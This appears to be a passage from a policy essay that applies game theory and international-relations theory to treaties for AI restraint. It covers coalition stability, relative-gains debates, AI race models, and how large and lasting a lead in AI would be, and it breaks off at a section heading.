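In the ten-state model, each of nine restrainers loses only a ninth of *d* to a single racer. But with AI, a single state with superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, in which case each restrainer would lose the whole of *d* as soon as any rival raced.

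A group smaller than ten would then gain from restraint only if it had at least 2.5 + *d* members, which means five when *d* is 2 and seven when *d* is 4. When *d* is above 6.5, only a coalition of all ten works. That threshold was 58.5 when each racer took only its own share, so the rule for how racers lose position can matter as much as the size of the stake.

Safety might also require restraint from every state. Suppose each of ten states gets a benefit of 10 if all of them show restraint, but nothing if even one races. A smaller group would then have no reason to restrain itself, whatever the stake. Without a stake, this is a trust dilemma. If the other nine restrain themselves, the last state gets 7.5 by joining them and 0 by racing.

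With a stake, the last state gets *d* by racing while the other nine hold back. If *d* is below 7.5, it still joins willingly. Above that, it joins only if it expects the others to start racing again when it refuses. They would have good reason to, since they would be making sacrifices for safety they did not get. Caparrós and Finus found that identical states could provide a weakest-link good without a treaty, but with a large enough stake they no longer can.

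### When only two or three states can race

A coalition that includes nearly every rival is much easier to imagine when there are few rivals. Suppose full restraint is worth 10 to each state before costs, however many states can race. With three capable states, each state's restraint gives each of the three a benefit of 10/3. The effort cost stays at 2.5, and *d* is still what a state would lose if it alone showed restraint.

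| Capable states | Stable size when *d* = 0 | When *d* = 5 | When *d* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | All restrain themselves without a treaty | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | All restrain themselves without a treaty | 2 | 2 |

With two or three capable states and no stake, there is no free-rider problem, because each state's own benefit is greater than its effort cost. A large enough stake creates the need for a treaty. When the stake *d* is 9, the treaty has to include every capable state, which is still only two or three signatures.

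This is the most hopeful result for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the United States and China as the preeminent powers in AI. If they were the only capable states, a treaty between them would include every country it needed. Either could also block the treaty by refusing to join, and no other country could make up for its absence by joining.

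More states may become able to race while a treaty is in force. Suppose three states have a pact and *d* is 9. If two more states start racing, each of the three goes from 7.5 to 6 − 2.5 − 4.5 = −1, and the pact fails. It could survive if one of the newcomers joined, so its members would need to start recruiting before those states were ready to race.

### Zagare's three-state arms race

Zagare also studied how a third state changes an arms race. In his game, three states each decide whether to arm.

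| States that do not arm | Each of them gets | Each state that arms gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

In this three-player prisoner's dilemma, each state gains 1/3 by arming, whatever the other two do, but all three would prefer that nobody armed than that everyone did.

Zagare argues that this game is harder to solve than the two-player version because it contains smaller dilemmas. Suppose State A arms. States B and C get a combined payoff of 2/3 if neither arms, 1/3 if one does and 0 if both do, so they do best as a pair if neither arms. But if one holds back, the other can raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming.

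This assumes that the remaining state would keep to the pact alone. If it armed in response, both states would get 0, so neither would gain by breaking the pact. A two-state coalition is therefore stable by the test used for environmental treaties. Zagare and the treaty economists assume the same preferences here but differ about how states react.

Zagare describes the state that arms alone as gaining a strategic advantage over the others, but he derives the numbers from an ordinary public good. Each state that does not arm gives up 1 and creates benefits worth 2, which all three states share equally. If two states do not arm, they create 4, so each of the three receives 4/3, and the two are left with 1/3 each after subtracting the 1 they gave up. The state that armed gains by not giving up the 1, and its weapons take nothing from its rivals.

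The payoffs in the table could also come from a contest for position. They would be the same if holding back cost nothing and gave every state a benefit of 1/3, but each armed state took 1/3 from each unarmed one.

The two explanations predict different coalition sizes once there are more states. Suppose there are ten, and the amounts that pass between any two of them stay the same. In the public-good version, two states gain by holding back together even if the other eight arm. In the positional version, five states holding back together would only break even, and it would take six to gain. We cannot work out from a three-state payoff table how many of ten states would have to cooperate unless we also know where the payoffs come from.

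### The ratio of benefits to costs

Zagare gives a general condition for when a group gains by holding back. Let *r* be the total benefit that one state's cooperation creates for all *n* states, divided by what it costs that state. A group of *m* states gains from cooperating if

*m* > *n*/*r*.

In his game, *n*/*r* is 3/2, so a coalition needs only two states to gain. If *r* were below 1.5, no pair could gain, and if it were above 3, each state would hold back out of self-interest.

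The condition also fits the ten-state example. Without a stake, one state's restraint creates benefits of 10 at a cost of 2.5, so *r* is 4 and *n*/*r* is 2.5. With *d* at 9, the benefits are 20 and the cost is 12.5, so *r* falls to 1.6 and *n*/*r* rises to 6.25. As the stake grows, *r* approaches 1 and the required group approaches all ten states.

Laboratory experiments give some support for thinking that the ratio matters as well as the number of players. Zagare reports that people cooperated less in three-player prisoner's dilemmas than in two-player ones, and that cooperation tended to fall further as groups grew. But Bonacich and colleagues (1976) found that larger groups cooperated more often if the gain from universal cooperation grew faster than the group.

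### Paying the holdouts to join

A coalition large enough to benefit its own members may be able to pay others to join. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Olson's Game of Collective Action* (Schofield, 1975) argues that once a coalition passes a certain size, it must keep growing until it includes everyone.

In Zagare's game, when two states hold back and the third arms, the two get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3. If the third joined them, the total would rise from 2 to 3. The first two could offer it 5/3 and keep 2/3 each, which would leave all three better off by 1/3.

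Paying outsiders to restrain themselves also works in the ten-state example, but a stake makes it expensive. Without a stake, each outsider gets 3 and would get 7.5 under full restraint, so it would gain even without payment. With the stake *d* at 9, each outsider gets 14 and would lose 6.5 by agreeing to full restraint. The seven members would have to pay the three outsiders at least 19.5 in total, or about 2.8 per member. That would leave each member with about 4.7, still more than the 1.5 it had before.

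The payments do not remove the temptation to leave afterwards. If one of the ten states left and the other nine carried on, it would get 18. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, call a coalition "potentially internally stable" if it produces enough to give every member what it could get by leaving. The ten would need 180 to meet that condition, but they have only 75 to share. Schofield's argument therefore requires some way to make states keep the bargain.

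Zagare sees something like Schofield's process in the naval conferences between the world wars. At Washington in 1921, Britain and the United States quickly agreed on the American plan, which would leave Japan with three-fifths of their strength in battleships. Japan wanted seven-tenths. To win Japan over, the other two had to add to their promise about Pacific fortifications by letting it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and scrap an older one instead.

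The method failed at Geneva in 1927. Britain and the United States could not agree on what equality in cruisers meant, so they had no joint offer, and Japan benefited from the quarrel. They settled the question in 1929 and brought Japan into a new agreement in London the following year. In 1934, however, Japan announced it would leave both treaties, which expired two years later.

At the Washington Naval Conference, Japan received military concessions rather than financial ones. Military concessions can make a bargain easier to arrange, since the parties are already negotiating over weapons, but each one also changes the balance that the treaty is meant to settle. Paying a holdout would avoid that problem only if it could not spend the money on the race.

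### Helping or hurting the states outside

Economists often predict a coalition's size from whether its growth helps or harms outsiders, a distinction associated with Sang-Seung Yi. In Eyckmans and Finus's terms, a coalition has positive externalities if its growth makes no outsider worse off and at least one better off. For example, when firms in a cartel cut production, firms outside it can also sell at higher prices. Such coalitions tend to stay small because outsiders benefit without joining. A coalition has negative externalities if its growth harms outsiders, as when a customs union puts a common tariff on their goods. This gives outsiders a reason to join, so these coalitions tend to be large.

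AI restraint has positive externalities, and a positional stake strengthens them. Without a stake, a state that keeps racing gains 1 from each additional restrainer. With *d* at 9, it gains 2, because it also takes position from the new restrainer. The stable coalition grows from three states to seven, even though Yi's distinction might lead us to expect stronger positive externalities to shrink it.

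This happens because the distinction is about whether outsiders want to join, while the stable size in the ten-state model depends on when members find restraint worthwhile. The three outsiders are content to stay out. The other seven stay together because each expects the rest to race if it leaves. That expectation is a less secure basis for a treaty than a benefit only members receive.

Members could create such a benefit by harming outsiders, perhaps by denying them chips or access to markets. The Montreal Protocol did this by threatening trade restrictions. If the other members will continue to cooperate whether or not a state joins, joining is worthwhile only if the penalty reduces an outsider's payoff by at least *c* + *d* − *b*. That is 1.5 when there is no stake (*d* = 0) and 10.5 when *d* is 9. A state that would gain a great deal from racing could therefore stay out despite trade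 restrictions strong enough to stop an ordinary free rider.

### Large coalitions without positional cost

Coalitions can also be large for reasons other than position. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that the usual prediction of small coalitions depends heavily on assumptions about the cost of cutting pollution. Earlier studies generally assumed that each further cut cost at least as much as the one before, and that the rate of increase never slowed as cuts deepened. Karp and Simon drop the second assumption and find that stable coalitions can then be of any size, even when countries have a lot to gain from cooperating.

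One of their examples involves countries that can replace coal with gas or solar power. Suppose there are ten countries. Switching to gas costs a country 0.9 and gives every country a benefit of 0.5, while switching to solar costs 4.45 and gives every country a benefit of 1. (These numbers are invented to fit their model.) A coalition of two to seven members does best with gas, and a coalition of eight or more does best with solar.

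In a coalition of eight, each member gets 8 − 4.45 = 3.55. If one leaves, the other seven switch to gas and the country that left gets 3.5, so each member is slightly better off staying. A coalition of eight is therefore stable, as is a coalition of two. If solar were the only alternative to coal, the stable size would be five. Adding a cheaper, weaker option can make the stable coalition larger or smaller.

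The large coalition survives because if one member left, all the others would do less. AI treaties could work the same way if a small group agreed only on safety testing while a large one agreed on a full pause. But the result is fragile, as Karp and Simon stress. If solar cost 4.65 instead of 4.45, members of the eight-country coalition would get 3.35 and would prefer to leave.

How members of an AI coalition react to a departure would be better evidence of whether they worry about position than the coalition's size. Even a large coalition would not prove that they do. If position were their main concern, they would respond far more strongly to losing a feared rival than to losing a friendly state with equally dangerous projects. The two losses would matter equally to them if they cared only about shared safety.

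## Whether relative gains matter less when there are more states

In the ten-state example, the fear of losing ground to rivals increased the number of states that a treaty needs. According to a well-known result in political science, this fear is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but matters less as the number of states grows. The two findings seem to conflict, but both can be right because the political science result is about deals that make their members stronger, while restraint can leave its members weaker than states outside the treaty.

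### Grieco, Snidal and Powell

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could often help states cooperate without a world government. They assumed that a state judges a deal by how much it gains itself (its absolute gain). Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that they had misunderstood realism, which stresses competition between states. Realists think a state also has to consider relative gains, or how its gain compares with the other side's. If State A would gain 3 from a trade deal and State B would gain 5, institutionalists expect A to sign, but realists expect it to hesitate because B could later use the extra 2 against it.

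The two camps can draw different lessons from the same game. In an example from the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), two states each lose 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if neither does. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both cooperate and 15 if neither does, which looks like a strong case for cooperation. But a state that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival has no preference between these outcomes, because the gap is zero in both. It would much rather defect while its rival cooperates, which would put it 10 ahead in a single round.

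Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains make cooperation harder between two states, but showed that they matter much less when there are more. An invented example, far simpler than his model, illustrates this. Suppose that each state values its own gain minus the average gain of all the others, and that two states sign a deal that brings each of them *g*. If no other states exist, the deal is worth *g* − *g* = 0 to each. If there are five states, only one of the four others gains anything, so the deal is worth *g* − *g*/4 = 0.75*g* to each signatory, which has gained as much as its partner and more than the other three.

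Bystanders can even change which game two states are playing. In the trust dilemma described earlier, each state gets 5 if both restrain themselves, but if only A races, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If A subtracts half of B's payoff from its own, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to A and racing alone is worth 3.5, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If there are also three bystanders who always get 0, and A subtracts half of the *average* payoff of the other four states, joint restraint is worth about 4.4 and racing alone about 3.9, so the game is a trust dilemma again.

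Snidal conceded that when a few states dominate world politics, relative gains may still affect which states cooperate with each other. This exception could easily apply to AI.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, above all whether a rival could benefit from using force. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that this concern was part of what states want. The blog post compares Powell's argument to economics, where a firm wants to maximise profit whether it is a monopoly or one of hundreds of competitors, but the market changes how it behaves.

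Suppose again that a deal brings A 3 and B 5. If B could never attack, A should take the 3. If B's larger gain might allow an attack that would make A lose 10, A should refuse if it thinks the chance of that attack is above 30%. In both cases A wants only the best result for itself. For AI, this means that a state should consider what its rivals could do to it as well as how many there are. A single rival that could disarm it would matter much more than ten rivals with better AI if it could defend itself against all ten.

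Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these points in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. He thought Powell's model was more constructive but left out other reasons for states to worry about relative gains. Powell defended the use of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal produced another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, without the assumptions that had troubled Grieco, so critics could not easily dismiss the result as a quirk of one model.

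### Mosher's two objections

Ten years later, *Relative Gains Concerns When the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) challenged two other assumptions. Mosher argued that states compare their gains as percentages, not amounts, and that new states usually appear because an existing one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. He found that under these conditions relative gains can keep obstructing cooperation even as the number of states increases.

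For example, suppose two states each have an economy of 100 and could sign a deal worth 10 to each. Both would grow by 10%, so neither would gain on the other. Now suppose one of them splits into two states of 50, and the large state signs a deal with one half that is worth 5 to each of them. The large state grows by 5%, its partner by 10% and the other half by nothing. The two small states grow by 5% on average, so the large state still makes no relative gain. If it compared amounts instead of percentages, it would be 2.5 ahead of their average.

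Mosher's point about percentages could matter for AI, since a small programme that gains as much as a large one is catching up in percentage terms. His point about break-ups probably doesn't apply, because more states are likely to get frontier AI by learning to build it, which adds competitors without splitting existing ones.

### When cooperation means giving something up

The example with *g* also works in reverse. Ignoring any improvement in safety for now, suppose two states agree to restrain themselves and each gives up *s*, while every other state carries on as before.

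| States in total | Each of the two is left with, if both gain *g* | Each of the two is left with, if both give up *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5*g* | −0.5*s* |
| 5 | 0.75*g* | −0.75*s* |
| 10 | 0.89*g* | −0.89*s* |

Two states with no other rivals can both restrain themselves without either falling behind. Each would still gain *s* by cheating, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. If three other states don't restrain themselves, each of the pair loses 0.75*s*. A pair that restrains itself therefore loses more when there are more outsiders, which is also why a higher stake made the stable coalition larger in the ten-state example.

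In both columns, a state gives less weight to its partner's gains and losses as the number of states rises, as Snidal argued. When both partners gain, this makes the agreement more attractive, because each worries less about the other's gain. When both give something up, it makes the agreement less attractive, because the partner's loss does less to offset the state's own.

Safety complicates matters because all states share it. A state that cared only about relative gains would therefore place no value on it. Most states presumably care about both absolute and relative gains. Suppose two states make a deal in which each gives up 3 and receives a benefit of 4, and each subtracts half of the other states' average gain from its own, much as in the rivalry utility. The result depends on whether outsiders also receive the benefit.

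| States in total | Value to each signatory if only the pair benefit | Value to each signatory if everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −0.83 |

Each signatory gains 1 in absolute terms in every row. When the benefit stays with the pair, as it might in a trade deal, adding states makes the deal more attractive. When everyone benefits, the outsiders get 4 without giving up 3, so the signatories fall further behind the average with each state added, and relative gains matter *more*.

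A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, similarly concludes that Snidal's result fails for public goods with many actors if states care about both absolute and relative gains. It describes his model as limited to two cooperating states. The conclusion comes from a master's dissertation, so it carries less authority than Snidal's work, but the table shows how such a reversal can happen.

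### Which rivals count

These examples assume that a state worries equally about all the others, which few states do. If two leading states each give 90% of their attention to the other and spread the remaining 10% over everyone else, each loses only 0.1*s* in relative terms from joint restraint, whether there are three outsiders or thirty. But trade deals between them would also be worth only 0.1*g*. Snidal's optimism about large numbers and the pessimistic result for restraint both depend on how many states a government fears.

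Political scientists have disagreed about whether arms races ever involve more than two states. Zagare cites Samuel Huntington's view that there had never been a three-way arms race, only separate two-way races that together looked like one. Zagare doubts this. Britain, the United States and Japan were all building against one another before the Washington Conference, and in the early 1890s Britain was watching the French and Russian navies while France was watching the Italian and German ones.

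If the AI race is mainly between the United States and China, each could join the other in a pause without losing much ground. An American ally that kept developing AI would worry the United States less than China, which might well count the ally's AI as American. China would then want the agreement to include the ally, even if the United States did not care. A middle power aligned with neither side would be a problem for both, but only if it could get close to the frontier during the pause.

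Companies are harder to classify. A government can restrain companies on its own territory by law, so it doesn't have to bargain with them as it would with a foreign state. But it may fear a foreign company as much as a foreign army if that company's models could strengthen a rival. Companies also add to the number of projects that might go wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

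The number of those programmes would matter even if few were reckless. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides what happens to everyone. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of releasing something catastrophic, the combined risk would be about 2% with two developers and about 52% with 72. Most small programmes may have no realistic chance of building anything so powerful, but this danger doesn't depend on whether any government regards them as rivals.

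### What happens when more teams join the race

More competitors can also make each one less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

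A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all of them choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

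*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Additional teams make everyone less careful because each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause a disaster. The advantage of taking a shortcut stays the same.

With *µ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
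|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Additional teams can make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. With *µ* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

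Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. When nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends on the product of the two, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.1 are as careful as two teams with an enmity of 0.5. A race may therefore be less dangerous if the teams that join it are friendly rather than hostile, although in the model, every team has the same enmity towards all the others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce their number and perhaps their hostility.

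The model does not include treaties, so it cannot predict how many teams would join one. It does suggest that if two states paused, the race among the remaining states would be more dangerous the more of them there were.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's last move. This is another reason for concern, because nine players can be behind in a race between ten, compared with only one in a race between two. Governments might be more cautious than the volunteers, or they might feel the pressure of falling behind more strongly.

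### If frontier AI spreads to more countries

The number of capable states could change quickly. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his analysis on the treaty proposal described earlier, which caps training compute.

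Barnett writes that the United States and China currently lead both AI development and world politics, so they could plausibly make an agreement and each bring in its allies. This would be harder if AI development spread to more countries, because an agreement would have to satisfy more governments. It would also be harder if more states stopped siding clearly with either power, because the two powers could no longer bring them in. He expects such geopolitical changes to be difficult to reverse.

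Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Barnett argues that the absolute number matters as well as the share, because a country with a tiny fraction of the world's chips might still have enough for one large training run. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refused to let others track their chips. But if such states had enough untracked chips, the agreement could become unworkable.

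Better algorithms could increase the number of capable states even if chips stopped spreading. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. About 400 chips could train an equally capable model after five years of progress at the slowest of these rates, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fastest.

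This is a particular problem for a treaty, because other states can catch up with the leaders if the leaders stop. In an open race, they keep advancing while other states reach the leaders' earlier level. A pause that began with two capable states might need to cover six a few years later. The treaty proposal's limits on research would slow the other states down, but Barnett expects the limits to be hard to verify, especially if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

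The way power is divided among states may affect a treaty as much as their number. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that decides how much to ask of others towards a public good, when asking too much will make some refuse. A very powerful leader forms a small coalition that contributes a lot, while a weaker one forms a larger coalition that contributes less. This suggests that if frontier AI spread and the leaders' advantage shrank, a treaty might gain members by asking them for less, perhaps safety tests instead of a cap. But the model does not include fear of rivals, and asking for less would do little for states that feared being overtaken.

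Having more states does have one advantage. Zagare reports Russell Hardin's finding that when three or more states face a prisoner's dilemma, a majority prefers full cooperation to any other outcome. In Zagare's arms race, for example, one state would rather be the only one to arm, but the other two would outvote it. With only two states, neither would have a majority. An international body with the power to enforce votes could act on such a majority, but no state has to obey a majority now.

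Barnett therefore wants governments to slow the spread while they still can. He recommends export controls on chip-making equipment, tracking devices on new chips, and selling small buyers access to large data centres instead of chips. These measures would keep the number of capable states low, which would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but they would also keep the current leaders ahead. A government outside that group could reasonably see the measures as an attempt to hold it back, and might respond by building its own chip industry, as Chinese companies are already trying to do.

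## How large and lasting the advantage from leading in AI would be

Every prediction so far has depended on the size of the advantage from leading in AI, which nobody has measured. It was the stake, *d*, in the ten-state example, the gap between winning and losing in the RAND game, and the winner's advantage, *W*, in Roussel and colleagues' model. AI restraint is close to an ordinary public good if this advantage is small, but a treaty may need to include every capable state if it is very large.

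The advantage from leading in AI depends on how far ahead the leader is, whether the lead grows or shrinks, how much military or economic power it brings, and how long that power lasts. Weakness in any one of these can remove most of the advantage. A two-year lead is of limited use to an army that takes ten years to adopt new software, but three months might be enough for a state that could disable its rival's defences in a week.

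### How far behind the followers are

The best public figures compare closed American models with open-weight ones, the strongest of which are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

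Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it depends on the date of measurement. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind at release. The lag at release seems to be shrinking, though three releases are weak evidence of a trend.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Tom's Hardware reports a figure of four months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For cyber capabilities, which matter more to a defence ministry, Barry puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap may also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,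 mentions a lag of up to nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

All these figures describe models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government would care most about those.

For a state considering restraint, the relevant quantity is how its lead would change if it slowed down, rather than the size of the lead today. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this argument about the United States and China in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. The second part would at least partly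 disappear if American progress stopped.

Suppose China is three months behind the United States and gets half of its progress from American sources. If the United States paused and China immediately lost those sources, China would need six months to catch up instead of three. Nobody knows the true share, but the example shows why a leader could pause for longer than its lead without being overtaken.

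### Whether a small lead would grow

People who favour racing often expect the lead to widen once AI does much of the work of AI research, because the state that reached this point first would use its better models to build still better ones. Patell and Guest (2026) accept in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small initial American lead might compound into a much larger one.

This could happen even if the rival never fell further behind in time. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, the next takes 6, the next 3, and so on, and the rival follows the same path 3 months later.

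| Months since the start | Generations the leader has finished | Generations the rival has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 23.3 | 5 | 2 |
| 23.9 | 7 | 2 |

The rival is always three months behind, but in the last three months the gap grows from one generation to five. If every generation took 12 months, a three-month delay would never put the rival more than one generation behind. The leader's advantage therefore depends on whether each generation speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

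Recent evidence on how large and lasting an AI lead would be is mixed. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

That is a steep rise, but it may not have sped up research much yet. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come as AI's share approached 100%, so a modest effect today is little evidence of whether a lead would widen later.

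Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

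Coming up with new ideas seems harder for AI than carrying them out. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

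Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a similar weakness in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly.

So far, AI seems to speed up the parts of research that people already know how to do. Followers can use the same help, sometimes by renting the leader's own models. A lead would compound only if the leader kept its best research tools to itself and those tools produced ideas that followers could not easily copy.

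### Why followers might keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Supporters of racing seem to expect that at some level a state could defeat any rival one level below. But it is also plausible that a state would need a much bigger lead, such as level 30 against level 15.

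At one level a month, Kimi's 93-day delay would amount to three levels. Progress would have to be five times as fast for the same delay to amount to fifteen. The levels are only an illustration, and nobody knows how many would be enough. The dispute over AI-driven research therefore matters a great deal to how large the advantage from leading would be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state could easily get so far ahead. Adding more computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. A follower can also distil the leader's models. They concede that better algorithms may not have diminishing returns, especially if AI discovers them.

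A rival state could close the gap faster by stealing the leader's models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model would avoid the cost of developing it but would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run far fewer copies.

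A state that could neither copy nor steal the leader's technology might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, as Katzke and Futerman fear. That would limit the leader's advantage but risk war.

AI capabilities tested on the battlefield are also spreading between states, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). The paper describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge.

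These arguments make a decisive lead look difficult to get under present conditions, but they don't rule one out, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it an open question. A determined leader could also work on several of the obstacles by improving its security, ending sales of access to its best models and keeping its research secret, though each of these would lose it money or slow it down.

### Turning better models into military power

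The most a leader in AI could gain is a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to take control over everyone else. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would need a way around nuclear deterrence. AI might help by locating hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or by directing fast autonomous weapons against command centres before anyone could order retaliation.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker also cannot rehearse the operation under real conditions.

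A disarming strike would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and an attacker can destroy each of them with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one warhead survives. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.95% per warhead. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many warheads at once, which would improve the attacker's odds. But the attacker would be relying on software it had never used in a war, and could lose its own cities if the software failed.

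Even a real advantage might not last. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may expect to catch up in AI, or to gain some other strategic advantage, in which case they would need to feel safe only until then. A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by using it to cripple its rivals' programmes, but it would have to be willing to attack them.

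Mistaken beliefs could still be dangerous, as they were in 1914. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might strike first if it wrongly believed its rival was about to disarm it.

Patell and Guest break this fear into three parts, each of which a rival may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a government thought each part was 50% likely, assuming the earlier parts were true, it would see a one-in-eight chance that all three were true. Persuading it that the last part was only 25% likely would halve that to one in sixteen.

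But promises of good behaviour are hard to believe when so much power is at stake. A state that intended to dominate others could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. A government that meant its promise might lose an election, or change its mind once domination became possible. The leader can therefore make its lead less valuable by limiting what it is able to do with it, but not simply by promising restraint.

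Outside nuclear strategy, AI's military value depends heavily on adoption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. An army with an advanced drone design still needs factories to build the drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

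Kapoor and colleagues make the same argument about society in general. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that adoption lags decades behind invention in many fields.

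If they are right, a few months' lead in the laboratory will usually disappear before it changes the balance of power. But slow institutions can also make a lead more valuable, if the defender is the one that has to adapt. A government that finds a flaw in its rival's computers can exploit it with a small team, while the rival may need years to replace the software.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

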